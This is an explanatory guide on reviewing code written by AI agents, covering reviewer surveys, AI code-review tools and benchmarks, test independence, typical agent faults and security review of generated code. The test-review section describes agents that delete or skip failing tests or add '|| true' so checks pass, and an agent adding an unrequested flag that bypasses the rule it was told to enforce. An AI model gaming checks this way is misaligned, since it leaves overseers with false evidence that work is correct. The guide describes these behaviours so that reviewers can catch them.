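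*Who Pays the Review Cost?* is about how individual reviewers decide what deserves their time. Rahman and colleagues emailed reviewers from projects with known agent activity and developers from 182 other established open-source projects, and also advertised on LinkedIn. After two months they had 239 usable responses from 31 countries. About half of the respondents had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. Two researchers independently sorted the written answers into themes, then compared results.

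Survey respondents rated how likely they were to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed CI. They did this for eight kinds of change, first when a person had written them and then when an AI had. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Kind of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
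| Tests for existing behavior | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring meant to keep behavior the same | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that does several things at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login and other security code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The drop is largest for restructuring, perhaps because passing tests are weak evidence that nothing else changed. The gaps are probably larger than the true effect of AI authorship, since the question about AI always came second and emphasized human explanation more.

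In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, most respondents set conditions before they start reading AI-written changes. Two-thirds want the tests to pass first, 56.9% want a clear description, and 41.8% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. Only 19.2% said they apply the same criteria whoever wrote the change. The researchers call the work that an unprepared change leaves to reviewers "reviewability debt". The figures are self-reported, and people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to answer.

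Such rules may be hardest on honest newcomers. A newcomer who used an agent carefully, and tested and understood the result, has no reputation to set her apart from someone who just pasted in a prompt. Rejection also drives people away. In an earlier study that Rahman and colleagues cite, about 30% of surveyed contributors whose pull requests had failed said the experience had discouraged them. Afroz and colleagues, whom Rahman and colleagues also cite, estimated that the merge rate of one-time contributors is 18% lower than it would have been without AI-generated contributions.

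Reviewers reply that their time is limited too. One described an unfair exchange as a change that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Even so, 55.6% say they would ask a newcomer who submitted suspected low-effort AI work to show that they understand it, and only 12.6% would close the submission because it looked like unedited AI output. Newcomers can also do the things that impress reviewers. A professional response to feedback strongly influences 82.4% of reviewers and good evidence of testing 81.2%, compared with 23.4% for an active GitHub profile.

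This is a good defense of rules that require evidence, since a careful newcomer can meet them. It doesn't justify closing pull requests unread, because a newcomer who gets no feedback can't show how she responds to it. Maintainers who receive more submissions than they can read may have no better option, but they could at least say what was missing and let the author try again.

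## Automated tests and AI reviewers as the first pass

Several programs have usually checked the discount-code fix before a colleague opens it, starting with the fastest. A formatter and a linter, which looks for common mistakes, take seconds. A type checker catches errors such as passing a date to a function that expects a number. The build assembles the code into a program, and the tests run it, which can take from a few seconds to an hour. If the team has an AI reviewer, it tends to run last.

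*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes a similar order at Anthropic. Before the author opens a pull request, the agent runs the tests, build and linter, and a second agent reads the diff. CI then repeats the checks on several platforms, and any failure blocks the merge. An AI review looks for bugs, and a separate pass looks for security problems. A person then approves the change if it is risky enough to need human approval.

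A type checker costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time on the same code, so an agent can fix the errors and rerun it without involving anyone. An AI review can cost $15 or more, and a second run may produce different comments. If the code doesn't build, the agent is about to change it, so a review of the broken version is mostly wasted. Running the automated checks first also leaves the AI reviewer with less to comment on. The order needn't be strict, though. Anthropic's AI reviewer can start as soon as a pull request opens, so it may run alongside CI. Running both at once costs more but shortens the author's wait.

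### What passing tests prove

A test runs some code and compares the result with the expected one. If a colleague wrote the test two years ago, a pass shows that the new change preserves behavior she cared about. New tests from the agent that wrote the code are weaker evidence, because the agent chose both the behavior and the expected result. Such tests are common. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a test file in 83.6% of tasks on a benchmark of bug reports from real projects.

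Suppose the shop's rule is that customers can use a discount code until the end of its last valid day, and an agent writes this:

```python
def is_valid(last_day, today):
    return today < last_day

def test_last_day():
    last_day = date(2026, 12, 31)
    assert not is_valid(last_day, today=last_day)
```

The comparison should be `<=`. The agent took "last valid day" to mean the day the code stops working, and it repeated that mistake in the test. The test passes and runs every line of the function. If a colleague later corrects the comparison, the test will fail, and she may conclude that her correction is wrong.

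Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much seeing faulty code weakens the tests a model writes. They had five language models solve short programming problems, kept only the wrong solutions, and asked the models to write tests for them. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written in a new conversation from the task description alone caught 25%. Asking a model that could see the code to reason step by step, or to check its tests afterwards, didn't close the gap. Most of the test suites ran more than 95% of the lines regardless of how they were written, so a coverage report wouldn't have revealed the difference.

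Both percentages are low partly because the researchers left out easy faults. They dropped any solution that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests and kept the hardest remaining one for each problem. The models were also small or old, so a current agent would probably catch more. But all five did better when they couldn't see the code, which is a good reason to separate the two jobs.

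One way to do this is to have an agent write tests from the specification in a new session without access to the code. For the shop, the specification could include the sentence "a code works at noon on its last valid day". A test of that sentence fails on the function above and exposes the bug.

The author can also read and commit the tests before the agent writes any code, then tell the agent to make them pass without editing them. Tests are usually easier to read than the code, and the reviewer can check that no later commit changed them. For bug fixes, *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) describes a strict rule from earlier research, in which a test counts only if it fails on the buggy code and passes on the developers' own fix. Filtering agents' patches through such tests substantially raised the share that were correct. An author has no official fix, so she can confirm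 only that a test fails on the buggy code, and she still has to check the expected result herself.

Mutation testing checks whether tests would fail if the code had a fault. A tool plants small faults in the code, one at a time, and runs the tests on each altered version. Suppose the shop's tests only cover December 1 and January 15. When the tool changes `<` to `<=`, both tests still pass, so the author learns that nobody has tested the last day. However, the tool can't check whether an expected result is right. The agent's `test_last_day` fails after the same change, so the tool counts it as a good test, even though `<=` is correct. Mutation testing is most useful once someone has checked the expected results against the specification.

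### How an AI reviewer works

An AI reviewer can find problems that nobody wrote a test for. Anthropic introduced one such reviewer, Code Review, in March 2026 and has documented it in detail. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* that Code Review is now generally available as part of a suite that also includes agents for repairing and approving pull requests. Teams can choose a Quick, Standard or Deep review for each repository.

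Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes how the product reviews a change. Several agents read the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different kind of problem. They can also consult the rest of the repository, which they would need to do to notice that a change to `discount_for` breaks the confirmation email. A verification step then checks each suspected bug against how the code behaves and drops the false alarms it finds. On Anthropic's own Claude Code team, several verifiers vote on each finding, according to Osmani, Lunt and Wang. The system removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts comments on the relevant lines. It labels each one "Important", "Nit" (minor) or "Pre-existing" (the bug was there before the change).

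A team can add its own instructions in a file called `REVIEW.md`. Anthropic suggests limiting the number of minor comments, skipping anything CI already enforces, and requiring the reviewer to cite a line of code for any claim about behavior. The shop could add that discount rates are always fractions. By default, the reviewer looks for bugs that would break the running software and doesn't comment on missing tests, so a team that wants comments on missing tests has to ask for them.

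Code Review doesn't block a merge by itself, even when it finds an Important bug. To block merges, a team must have its CI read the number of findings and fail the change. A review that crashes or times out doesn't block the merge either, and it doesn't restart automatically, so an author who sees no comments should check that the review finished.

Teams can set the reviewer to rerun after every push, which multiplies the cost and can start a long exchange between two agents. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request at Anthropic went through more than fifty review rounds overnight, and that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. At the average price of $15 to $25 per review, fifty rounds would cost a customer $750 to $1,250. Anthropic recommends telling the reviewer to stop raising new minor points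 after the first round.

### What Anthropic reports about its reviewer

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) gives the company's own figures from months of internal use:

| Size of change | Changes with at least one finding | Average findings per change |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 lines | 31% | 0.5 |
| Over 1,000 lines | 84% | 7.5 |

The company also says that engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, a review takes about 20 minutes on average, and the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. In one case the reviewer flagged a one-line change that would have broken authentication for a live service. The engineer later said they wouldn't have caught it.

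These figures come from the seller and leave out how many bugs the reviewer missed. The error rate is probably also too low, since an engineer who ignores a bad comment may not bother to mark it. Anthropic does learn of some misses later. A member of the Claude Code team told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that when a change causes an incident, the team adds it to a set of test cases for future versions of the reviewer.

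### False alarms and missed defects

To judge an AI reviewer, a team needs to know its precision (the share of its warnings that are right) and its recall (the share of real defects it catches). Suppose 20 of 100 changes contain a serious defect, and the reviewer catches 60% of the defects and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other changes.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
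| Serious defect | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| No serious defect | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The reviewer flags 20 changes, 12 of them correctly, so its precision is 60%. It misses 8 serious defects among the 80 changes it doesn't flag, so an unflagged change has a 10% chance of a serious defect, down from 20% before the review. Anyone who merges all 80 without reading them also merges those 8 defects.

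Precision also depends on how many of the changes have serious defects. If only 5 of the 100 did, the same reviewer would catch 3 and raise 9 or 10 false alarms, so only about a quarter of its warnings would be right. A careful team may therefore find a reviewer noisy even if a careless team finds it useful. Developers of these tools can reduce missed defects by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. *CR-Bench* (2026) observes that agents tend either to make few comments and risk missing critical problems, or to catch more problems but bury them in comments that nobody acts on.

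Yang, He and colleagues (2026) report the best recent results for recall in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. They collected bugs that people had found and fixed in 98 open-source projects, traced each to the pull request that introduced it, and had AI agents review that pull request without telling them it contained a bug. Claude Opus 5 described the bug in its five highest-ranked comments 71.9% of the time, at an average cost of $2.97. Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time.

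Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge, and Opus 5 found 79.6% of that half. The other half were discovered only after the merge, and Opus 5 found 64.2% of those. The second figure is probably the better guide to what an AI reviewer adds, because people had missed those bugs. Yang and colleagues estimate that people and the agent together would catch 82.1% of all the bugs. That total counts all of the first half and 64.2% of the second, so it would be lower for a team whose reviewers catch less than half of the bugs.

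The agents did worse on large changes and on two big private repositories, where performance fell by up to 25.5%. Part of the reason is that only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff alone, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Across all the models, the agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. Only about 8% of their steps involved running code. An inaccurate description can evidently mislead an AI reviewer as well as a person. In one case, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the code was supposed to do.

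Older systems score much lower. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 pull requests from 11 Python projects. Each pull request had one known defect that was still present after the merge, and the best reviewer caught about a third of them. The tests used older models, and most of the systems only had a model read the diff once, or read it and then criticize its own review. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), existing tools found about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised.

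Neither kind of recall test gives a proper false-alarm rate. Opus 5 wrote about six comments per change in Yang and colleagues' tests, and the benchmark checks only whether one of them describes the known bug. Pereira and colleagues had AI judges rate whether comments were useful. The judges rated 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist useful, but the tool detected only 8.1% of the known defects. A team could easily be happy with a reviewer like this, because its comments are mostly sensible and nobody sees the bugs it misses. Pereira and colleagues advise teams to test a reviewer on defects they already know about.

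A study of real pull requests is less favorable to AI reviewers but harder to interpret. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined agent pull requests on GitHub that had received comments but no formal approval or rejection. Projects merged 45.20% of the 281 that only automated reviewers had commented on, compared with 68.37% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. For the 98 pull requests in the automated group that were closed without merging, the researchers counted a comment as signal if it contained keywords for serious matters such as crashes, security or performance. In 60.2% of these pull requests, at most 30% of the comments were signal. Twelve of the 13 automated reviewers averaged less than 60% signal.

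The evidence doesn't really support the researchers' conclusion that noisy comments contribute substantially to abandonment. They measured noise only in pull requests that failed, so merged ones may have been just as noisy. Pull requests that no person commented on may also have been abandoned because nobody wanted them. The keyword method can miss useful comments, such as "this rejects codes on their last valid day," which describes a serious bug without mentioning a crash. GitHub's security scanner was the reviewer with the most closed pull requests, 36 of the 98. The study is better evidence that many automated comments in 2025 were about minor matters than that they caused the changes to be abandoned.

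### When the same model writes and reviews

If the agent reviews its own discount-code fix, it may misread "last valid day" again. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two checks reduce errors only to the extent that they fail independently. In the example above, the reviewer misses 8 of 20 defects. A second reviewer with the same recall would miss about 3 of those 8 if its blind spots were unrelated to the first reviewer's, and all 8 if they were identical.

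Models also tend to judge their own code leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that they rated their own patches as more correct than identical patches attributed to other models. Starting the review in a new conversation removes the reminder of who wrote the code and the reasoning behind it. The Claude Code team does this before opening a pull request. A course at UT Austin teaches a version that also uses a different model as the reviewer. Claude reviews Codex's change, or Codex reviews Claude's, and the reviewer can read the repository but not edit it.

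A fresh conversation doesn't change what a model learned in training, and different models often make the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests in that analysis, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more errors in common.

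Whether it helps to have a different model review the code seems to depend heavily on which model reviews it. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solve programming problems, then had each review and revise both models' solutions.

| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong solutions fixed | Correct solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
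| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5's code improved when it reviewed its own work, and slightly more when Claude reviewed it. Claude's code did not improve after its own review and got worse after GPT-5.5's. Claude was the better coder on these problems, so a team that picks a second model only because it is different may let a weaker model overrule a stronger one. Much of this harm came from letting the reviewer change the code. If the reviewer could only comment, the model that wrote the code could reject bad advice.

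Changing an AI reviewer's instructions may help more than changing the model. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to list its findings more comprehensively, its detection rate rose 5.3 percentage points at about the same cost. Combining three reviews by the same model added 3.5 points, and combining reviews by three different models added 2.5, each at about three and a half times the cost. The extra instructions made almost no difference to Claude Opus 5, which already wrote longer reviews.

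Newer models don't solve the problem by themselves either. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and four Claude models, review pairs of solutions to the same request, one correct and one wrong. The models accepted the correct solution and rejected the wrong one in only 4% to 19% of pairs. Seven lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong solutions, and three strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. At those rates, a lenient reviewer would miss 15 to 19 of the 20 defects in the earlier example, and a strict one would raise 33 to 46 false alarms.

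These results are much worse than Yang and colleagues', probably because the tasks were different. The wrong solutions in this experiment rested on false assumptions, which are hard to detect without knowing what is true. Starting a new conversation or using another company's model doesn't give a reviewer the shop's definition of "last valid day". The author can supply it in the pull request's description or in `REVIEW.md`, provided that she writes it herself and doesn't let the agent infer it from the code.

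## How a person reads an agent's change

By the time a colleague opens the discount-code fix, the tests have passed and an AI reviewer may have commented on it. She knows things those checks probably missed, such as that the mobile app has its own checkout or that the team is changing how it stores prices. To use that knowledge well, she shouldn't read the diff from top to bottom.

Google's *Navigating a CL in review* (CL, short for changelist, is Google's term for a change) tells reviewers to decide first whether a change makes sense, then read its most important part, then the rest. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* adds checks for mistakes that agents often make. The order below combines their advice and adds a pass for omissions.

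| Pass | Open first | Question to answer | Send the change back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The bug report, then the description | Is this the right problem? | Nobody needs the change, or its purpose won't fit in one sentence |
| Design | The file with the most changes to logic | Does the solution fit the system? | The code is in the wrong place or extends something the team is removing |
| Tests | CI settings and test files | Would these tests fail if the code were wrong? | The change weakens a check without a good reason |
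| Risky paths | The code where a mistake would cost most | Is every line right for every input? | The author can't explain a line that matters |
| Omissions | The bug report again, and code that uses the changed functions | What should have changed but didn't? | The change leaves out a case the request covers |

### What happens in each pass

The reviewer reads the bug report before the agent's description because the description explains what the agent did, and reading it first may lead the reviewer to judge only whether the agent did it well. For example, if customers can use old discount codes because staff typed the wrong dates, a new date check at checkout could work perfectly without fixing the problem. Google advises reviewers to reject a misdirected change immediately but politely, and to suggest an alternative. If unwanted changes keep arriving, it recommends more discussion before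 anyone writes code. With agents, that could mean agreeing on the wording of the task.

In the design pass, the reviewer might find that the agent put the date check in the web page that displays the basket. This works for web customers, but the mobile app sends its orders straight to the server, so the check belongs on the server. Google tells reviewers to report a design problem like this before reading further, because fixing it may remove much of the remaining code. A reviewer who can't tell which part of the change is the main one can ask the author or request that the change be split. GitHub suggests searching the repository for an existing equivalent of every new helper function.

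When reviewing the tests, the reviewer first checks whether the agent has weakened them. An agent that can't get a test to pass may delete or skip it, or add `|| true` to the test command, which makes the command report success even when tests fail. GitHub has reviewers look for such changes before they read any application code. A team could reasonably do the same, since the check takes a minute or two and a passing result means little if the agent has switched off the failing test. The reviewer then compares the tests' expected results with the bug report.

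The reviewer reads line by line only in the fourth pass, and only where a mistake could do serious harm. For the discount fix, she could follow a discount code from the box where the customer types it, through the lookup, the date check and the calculation, to the amount charged. She also tries an empty code, a discount of zero and the largest order the shop accepts. Code that handles logins, permissions or input from untrusted users also needs a security review.

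Omissions are hard to see because a diff shows only what changed. For example, the shop's staff may take phone orders on a separate screen that needs the same date check, and customers need a message explaining why a discount code failed. The reviewer finds such omissions by searching for other code that uses discounts and imagining a customer's whole purchase.

Farrag offers some evidence that reviewers are good at spotting files that a change should have included. When a comment named a file outside the change, the change's author then edited that file in the same pull request 10.9% of the time, 11.7 times the rate for another file picked from the same folder. This doesn't prove that the comments caused the edits, since the change's author may already have planned some of them.

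Google and GitHub give no measurements to support their reading orders, but practitioners in a design study with the toolmaker JetBrains arrived at a similar one. Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, describe a workflow that goes from an overview to single files and then to small groups of related edits. In a survey of 43 practitioners, 63% expected a tool built this way to reduce their effort. They had only watched an animated demonstration, so this says little about whether they would find more faults. (The researchers received 97 responses and discarded 54 because they appeared to come from language models.)

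### Faults typical of agents' code

Suppose the agent wrote this for the shop:

```python
def shop_date():
    return datetime.now().date()

def discounted_total(order, code, allow_expired=False):
    try:
        last_day = load_last_day(code)
    except Exception:
        last_day = None
    if last_day and shop_date() > last_day and not allow_expired:
        return order.total
    rate = code.rate or 0.10
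    return round(order.total * (1 - rate), 2)
```

The change looks tidy and passes a test in which SAVE10 works today and stops working after its last day, but it has five faults.

The line that sets `rate` is plausible but wrong. It is supposed to use 10% when a code has no rate. But some of the shop's codes give free delivery and no discount, so their rate is 0. Python's `or` treats 0 as missing, so customers who use those codes also get 10% off. GitHub's examples of this kind of fault include lists that lose an item between pages and missing permission checks in code that no test reaches.

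Reviewers often complain about such faults. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) appear to draw on the same survey of 239 people as in their work on review costs. Of the 158 who explained why AI-written changes are harder to approve, 29.1% described code that looks right but isn't, and 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project, which underlies the next two faults.

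The agent wrote `shop_date()` although the shop's code already had `shop_today()`. The new function uses the server's time zone instead of the shop's, so if the server is in London and the shop is in New York, codes stop working at 7 p.m. on their last day. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents introduced significantly more redundant code than people did, although Farrag notes that the study covered a single Python project. GitHub advises reviewers to insist that the author remove duplicates before the merge, because agents will later find and copy them.

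The calculation also follows an old pattern. Suppose the team is switching from decimal dollars to whole cents to avoid rounding errors, but most of the code still uses dollars. An agent that searches for examples will mostly find the old way. Its new lines will match the lines around them, so only a reviewer who knows about the switch would object. The team can help prevent this by writing the switch down where the agent will read it.

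Nobody asked for `allow_expired`. The agent may have added it to make testing easier, but any code that calls the function can now turn off the rule the change was supposed to enforce. Additions like this are easy to approve because each seems harmless and slightly helpful. The reviewer can catch them by checking which sentence of the request each part of the change serves.

Finally, the function hides an error. If the database is unavailable, `except Exception` catches the failure and sets `last_day` to `None`, which this shop treats as no expiry date. Every expired code then works until the database recovers, and the team gets no warning. The right fix is usually to let the error through, or to log it and refuse the code. A reviewer can search a diff for `except` (`catch` in many other languages) in seconds and then check what each one does with the error.

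These faults don't show that agents' code is worse overall. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests in popular Python projects with the same number from people. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. But people mainly gave the agents repetitive, well-defined tasks, and the comparison leaves out pull requests that reviewers rejected.

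### What reviewers write on agents' changes

In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, Haider and Zimmermann (2026) sorted 19,450 inline comments on 3,177 agent pull requests into 12 themes. The comments come from the same collection of GitHub projects that Karthik and Ehsani used. The table shows the most common themes as shares of the 19,007 comments that received a valid label.

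| Theme | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Features, logic and correct behavior | 38.5% |
| Restructuring, simplifying and removing redundancy | 14% |
| Documentation | 11.4% |
| Style and formatting | 10.3% |
| Undoing or restoring something | 10% |
| Tests | Just over 5% |
| Dependencies and imports | 3.3% |
| Security and reliability | 2.9% |

The first theme is too broad to measure bugs, because it also covers comments about new features and the choice of approach. The comments about undoing changes fit the complaint about unrequested additions, since a reviewer who asks an author to restore a file is often objecting to an edit the task didn't need. None of the 12 themes isolates swallowed errors, so the study doesn't show how common they are.

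Haider and Zimmermann also compared merged pull requests with ones that people closed without merging. Comments about documentation were more common on the merged ones (13.0% against 10.1%), and comments about tests were more common on the unmerged ones (6.5% against 5.4%). Security was the main theme in 5.6% of unmerged pull requests and 3.1% of merged ones. People may ask for better documentation mostly when they already intend to accept the code. The differences are small, though, and the researchers did not correct for the many comparisons they ran.

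A small language model assigned the themes. Its labels matched a human labeler's on 78.6% of a 571-comment sample, so perhaps one label in five is wrong. Haider and Zimmermann also don't report removing comments by bots, and *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents dominate the reviews of AI-generated pull requests. Haider and Zimmermann's percentages may therefore partly describe what AI reviewers write.

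Farrag removed comments from bot accounts and searched the rest for references to existing code that the change hadn't modified. On one pull request, the reviewer's whole comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function." The function was in a file the agent hadn't touched. On another, the reviewer pointed out that the project more commonly used a different version of the function the agent had chosen. Of the comments with such references, 58.2% named a function, class or similar item.

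These references become more common as projects grow. With ten times as many code files, the odds that a comment on an agent's change contains one are about 35% higher, and most of the increase occurs between small and mid-sized projects. This isn't good evidence that agents in particular have trouble navigating large projects, because comments on changes without signs of an agent show a similar increase, and large projects have more code to point to. It does suggest that reviewers of either kind of change should keep a search window open next to the diff.

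### How much one person can read

At Fagan's 1976 rate of 150 lines an hour, an 800-line change takes five hours and 20 minutes to review. A developer reading alone in a modern language can probably go faster than IBM's inspection meetings did, but even at four times that rate, the change takes 80 minutes.

GitHub's timed plan for reviewing an agent's pull request takes ten minutes. Reading all 800 lines in that time would mean reading at 32 times Fagan's rate. The plan instead gives three minutes to following one important path and the rest to sorting, searching and checking. Ten minutes may be enough to decide that a large change should go back, but an approval after ten minutes means that the reviewer looked at the most important path and trusted the tests for everything else.

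Giving reviewers more time doesn't fully solve the problem, because their attention also seems to get worse as changes get bigger. Bosu and colleagues (2015), whom Farrag cites, found that the share of useful review comments drops as a change touches more files. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports a similar problem with complex code. In its experiment, 385 participants reviewed a change and decided whether to accept a suggested revision to it. Those who saw more complex code accepted wrong revisions significantly more often.

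Some people reject more changes when they are unsure. But when code is hard to follow, accepting the change is also the easiest way to finish the review. A reviewer who notices that she has stopped following the code should treat that as a reason to send the change back for simplification, even if she has found no bug.

### Polished code and confident descriptions

Untidy code used to be a useful warning, because a developer who left misleading names and skipped the tests had often rushed the logic too. Agents produce neat names, comments and tests whether or not the logic is right, so a reviewer can now infer much less from neatness. In describing a change, an agent can also state a guess, such as one about time zones, as confidently as a fact from the bug report.

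Heander and colleagues asked 17 practitioners, mostly software developers, what makes agents' multi-file changes hard to review. In a vote on which groups of problems were dangerous, trust received 12 of the 17 votes. The researchers argue that because an agent doesn't show where it was unsure, reviewers can't match their effort to the risk, so they read every part of a change with the same level of care, whether high or low.

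Most reviewers say they are already suspicious of AI-written changes. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 52.7% of respondents reported high or very high initial trust in the correctness of a person's change, and 15.5% did for an AI's. When deciding whether they have checked an AI's change enough, respondents said they rely less on tests and more on their own reasoning through the critical cases than they do for a person's change. If they couldn't verify part of a change in time, 19.4% said they would block a person's change until someone resolved the doubt, and 43.9% said they would block an AI's.

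People don't always review the way they say they do, so experiments are more informative than self-reports. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers each review the same four pieces of code. Randomly assigned commit messages said that the author had or hadn't used AI. The label made no detectable difference to how the engineers rated the code or its author. The experiment with 385 participants, where accepting a wrong revision counted as a mistake, also found no support for an effect of the label.

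The Microsoft result may not apply elsewhere. Nearly all the engineers used AI to write code themselves. Reviewers who hadn't adopted AI rated people who used it as less competent in an earlier study at a Chinese technology company, cited by Butler and colleagues. Some participants in the Microsoft experiment may also have missed the label. Most importantly, the experiment measured ratings and didn't count how many of the planted bugs people found.

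Engineers rated identical code as slightly lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was attributed to a junior developer instead of a principal engineer. Developers who use Claude Code or Codex usually open the resulting pull requests under their own names, so a senior developer's title may improve how reviewers rate her agent's code, even if she barely looked at it. Teams could easily hide titles on the review page.

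None of these experiments varied how polished the code was or how confident its description sounded. The closest is *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), in which 34 participants saw an AI reviewer's advice with different amounts of explanation. More explanation raised their trust in the tool, but trust didn't correlate with following its advice. The study was too small to rule out an effect. *More Code, Less Reuse* found that reviewers' comments on agents' changes were more often neutral or positive in tone, and GitHub's guide presents this as reviewers feeling better about approving those changes. A polite comment is weak evidence of that, especially when the reviewer knows the comment can't hurt anyone's feelings.

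It is plausible that polish makes reviewers more likely to approve a change, but this is mostly untested. Reviewers can still guard against it with little effort. Before opening the diff, they can write down two or three things the code must do, including one awkward case, and then look for the lines that do them. Running the code also helps, because a confident description doesn't change how the code behaves.

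### Repair, return or discard

A reviewer who finds a fault can fix it, return the change to its author, or recommend discarding it. GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot* explains that a reviewer can check out the agent's branch and edit the code, or leave comments asking the agent for changes. Discarding the change is now realistic too, because an agent can often produce another version within the hour.

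If a reviewer rejects an 800-line change after reading all of it, she may have to read another 800 lines, because the agent may have changed parts she had already approved. Discarding a change therefore makes the most sense in the first two passes, when she has read little and a wrong purpose or design would spoil everything built on it. By the fourth pass she has spent hours on the review, and a small repair is usually better.

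The reviewer could change `code.rate or 0.10` in the function above herself in a minute, but that would make her partly an author. If the team requires approval from someone other than the last person to push, she would then need another colleague to approve the new version. She would also hide the mistake from the developer who submitted the code, who may give the agent a similar task tomorrow. Making the fix herself works best when the fault has one obvious fix, and she should mention the change in a comment.

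The reviewer should send the change back to its author if someone has to make a decision, such as what the shop does when it can't load an expiry date. The author should decide this before asking the agent to edit anything. GitHub recommends sending comments to its agent in a batch, which also lets the author notice when two of them conflict. When the new commits arrive, the reviewer should read everything that changed since her last review, because an agent that fixes one line may also change the lines around it.

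Sending a change back to the agent can also take a lot of time. Rahman and colleagues report that in 278,790 review conversations Zhong and colleagues analyzed, people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on code written by people. GitHub warns that agents sometimes miss the point of a careful comment and make no progress when the reviewer tries again. It is probably best to stop after two failed rounds on the same point. By then the problem is likely to be in the task description or the conversation the agent is working from, and starting over removes both.

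Maintainers sometimes reject a change only because nobody has time to review it. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, describes how the maintainers of the programming language OCaml rejected an AI-generated pull request of 13,000 lines for this reason, though the code wasn't necessarily bad. At Fagan's rate, one person would have needed about 87 hours to review it.

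Some of the work can be reused even if the code is discarded. The reviewer can add the tests she has checked against the bug report to the new branch before the agent starts, and include her comments in the new task description. For the shop, the description would now include instructions to use `shop_today()`, calculate in whole cents, accept a rate of zero and refuse a code whose expiry date won't load.

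## Security review of generated code

Reviewers usually start from the request and check whether the change fulfills it. In a security review, they look for what an attacker could make the code do, so they start with the inputs that strangers control, the permissions the code runs with and the data it can reach.

Suppose the shop's customers want their invoices for tax purposes. An agent adds an endpoint, an address on the server that a browser or app can call, which exports a customer's invoices as a CSV file, a simple spreadsheet format:

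```python
from invoice_csv_tools import to_csv

@app.get("/customers/<int:customer_id>/invoices/export")
@login_required
def export_invoices(customer_id):
    status = request.args.get("status", "paid")
    rows = db.execute(
        "SELECT id, issued_on, total FROM invoices "
        f"WHERE customer_id = {customer_id} AND status = '{status}'"
    )
    return to_csv(rows)
```

With a working `to_csv`, customer 17 can log in, click "Export" and get her paid invoices, so the feature does what she asked for. It also has three security faults.

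| Fault | What an attacker could do | Pass that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody on the team knows the package `invoice_csv_tools` | Publish a package under that name and run code on the shop's server | New dependencies |
| The query includes whatever text the caller sends as `status` | Rewrite the query and read every customer's invoices | Static analysis |
| Nothing checks that the invoices belong to the caller | Change 17 to 18 in the address and download someone else's invoices | Manual reading, or a test with two customers |

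The searches for secrets, new packages and known patterns are mostly automatic, so a team can run them on every change. People can then spend their time on changes that touch logins, payments or customers' data.

### Leaked secrets and unknown packages

The review starts with secrets because a leaked password is usable as soon as the agent pushes it, whether or not anyone merges the change. An agent might paste the database password into a settings file to get the export working, or copy real invoices into a test as sample data. Secret scanners look for strings in known formats, such as cloud providers' access keys, and for long random-looking strings. They can easily miss a password like `invoices2026`, and they generally don't recognize private data like the copied invoices.

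The scan has to cover every commit on the branch, because a key that the agent added in one commit and removed in the next is still in the history. If the scan finds a working key, the team should cancel it and issue a new one, since someone may already have copied it.

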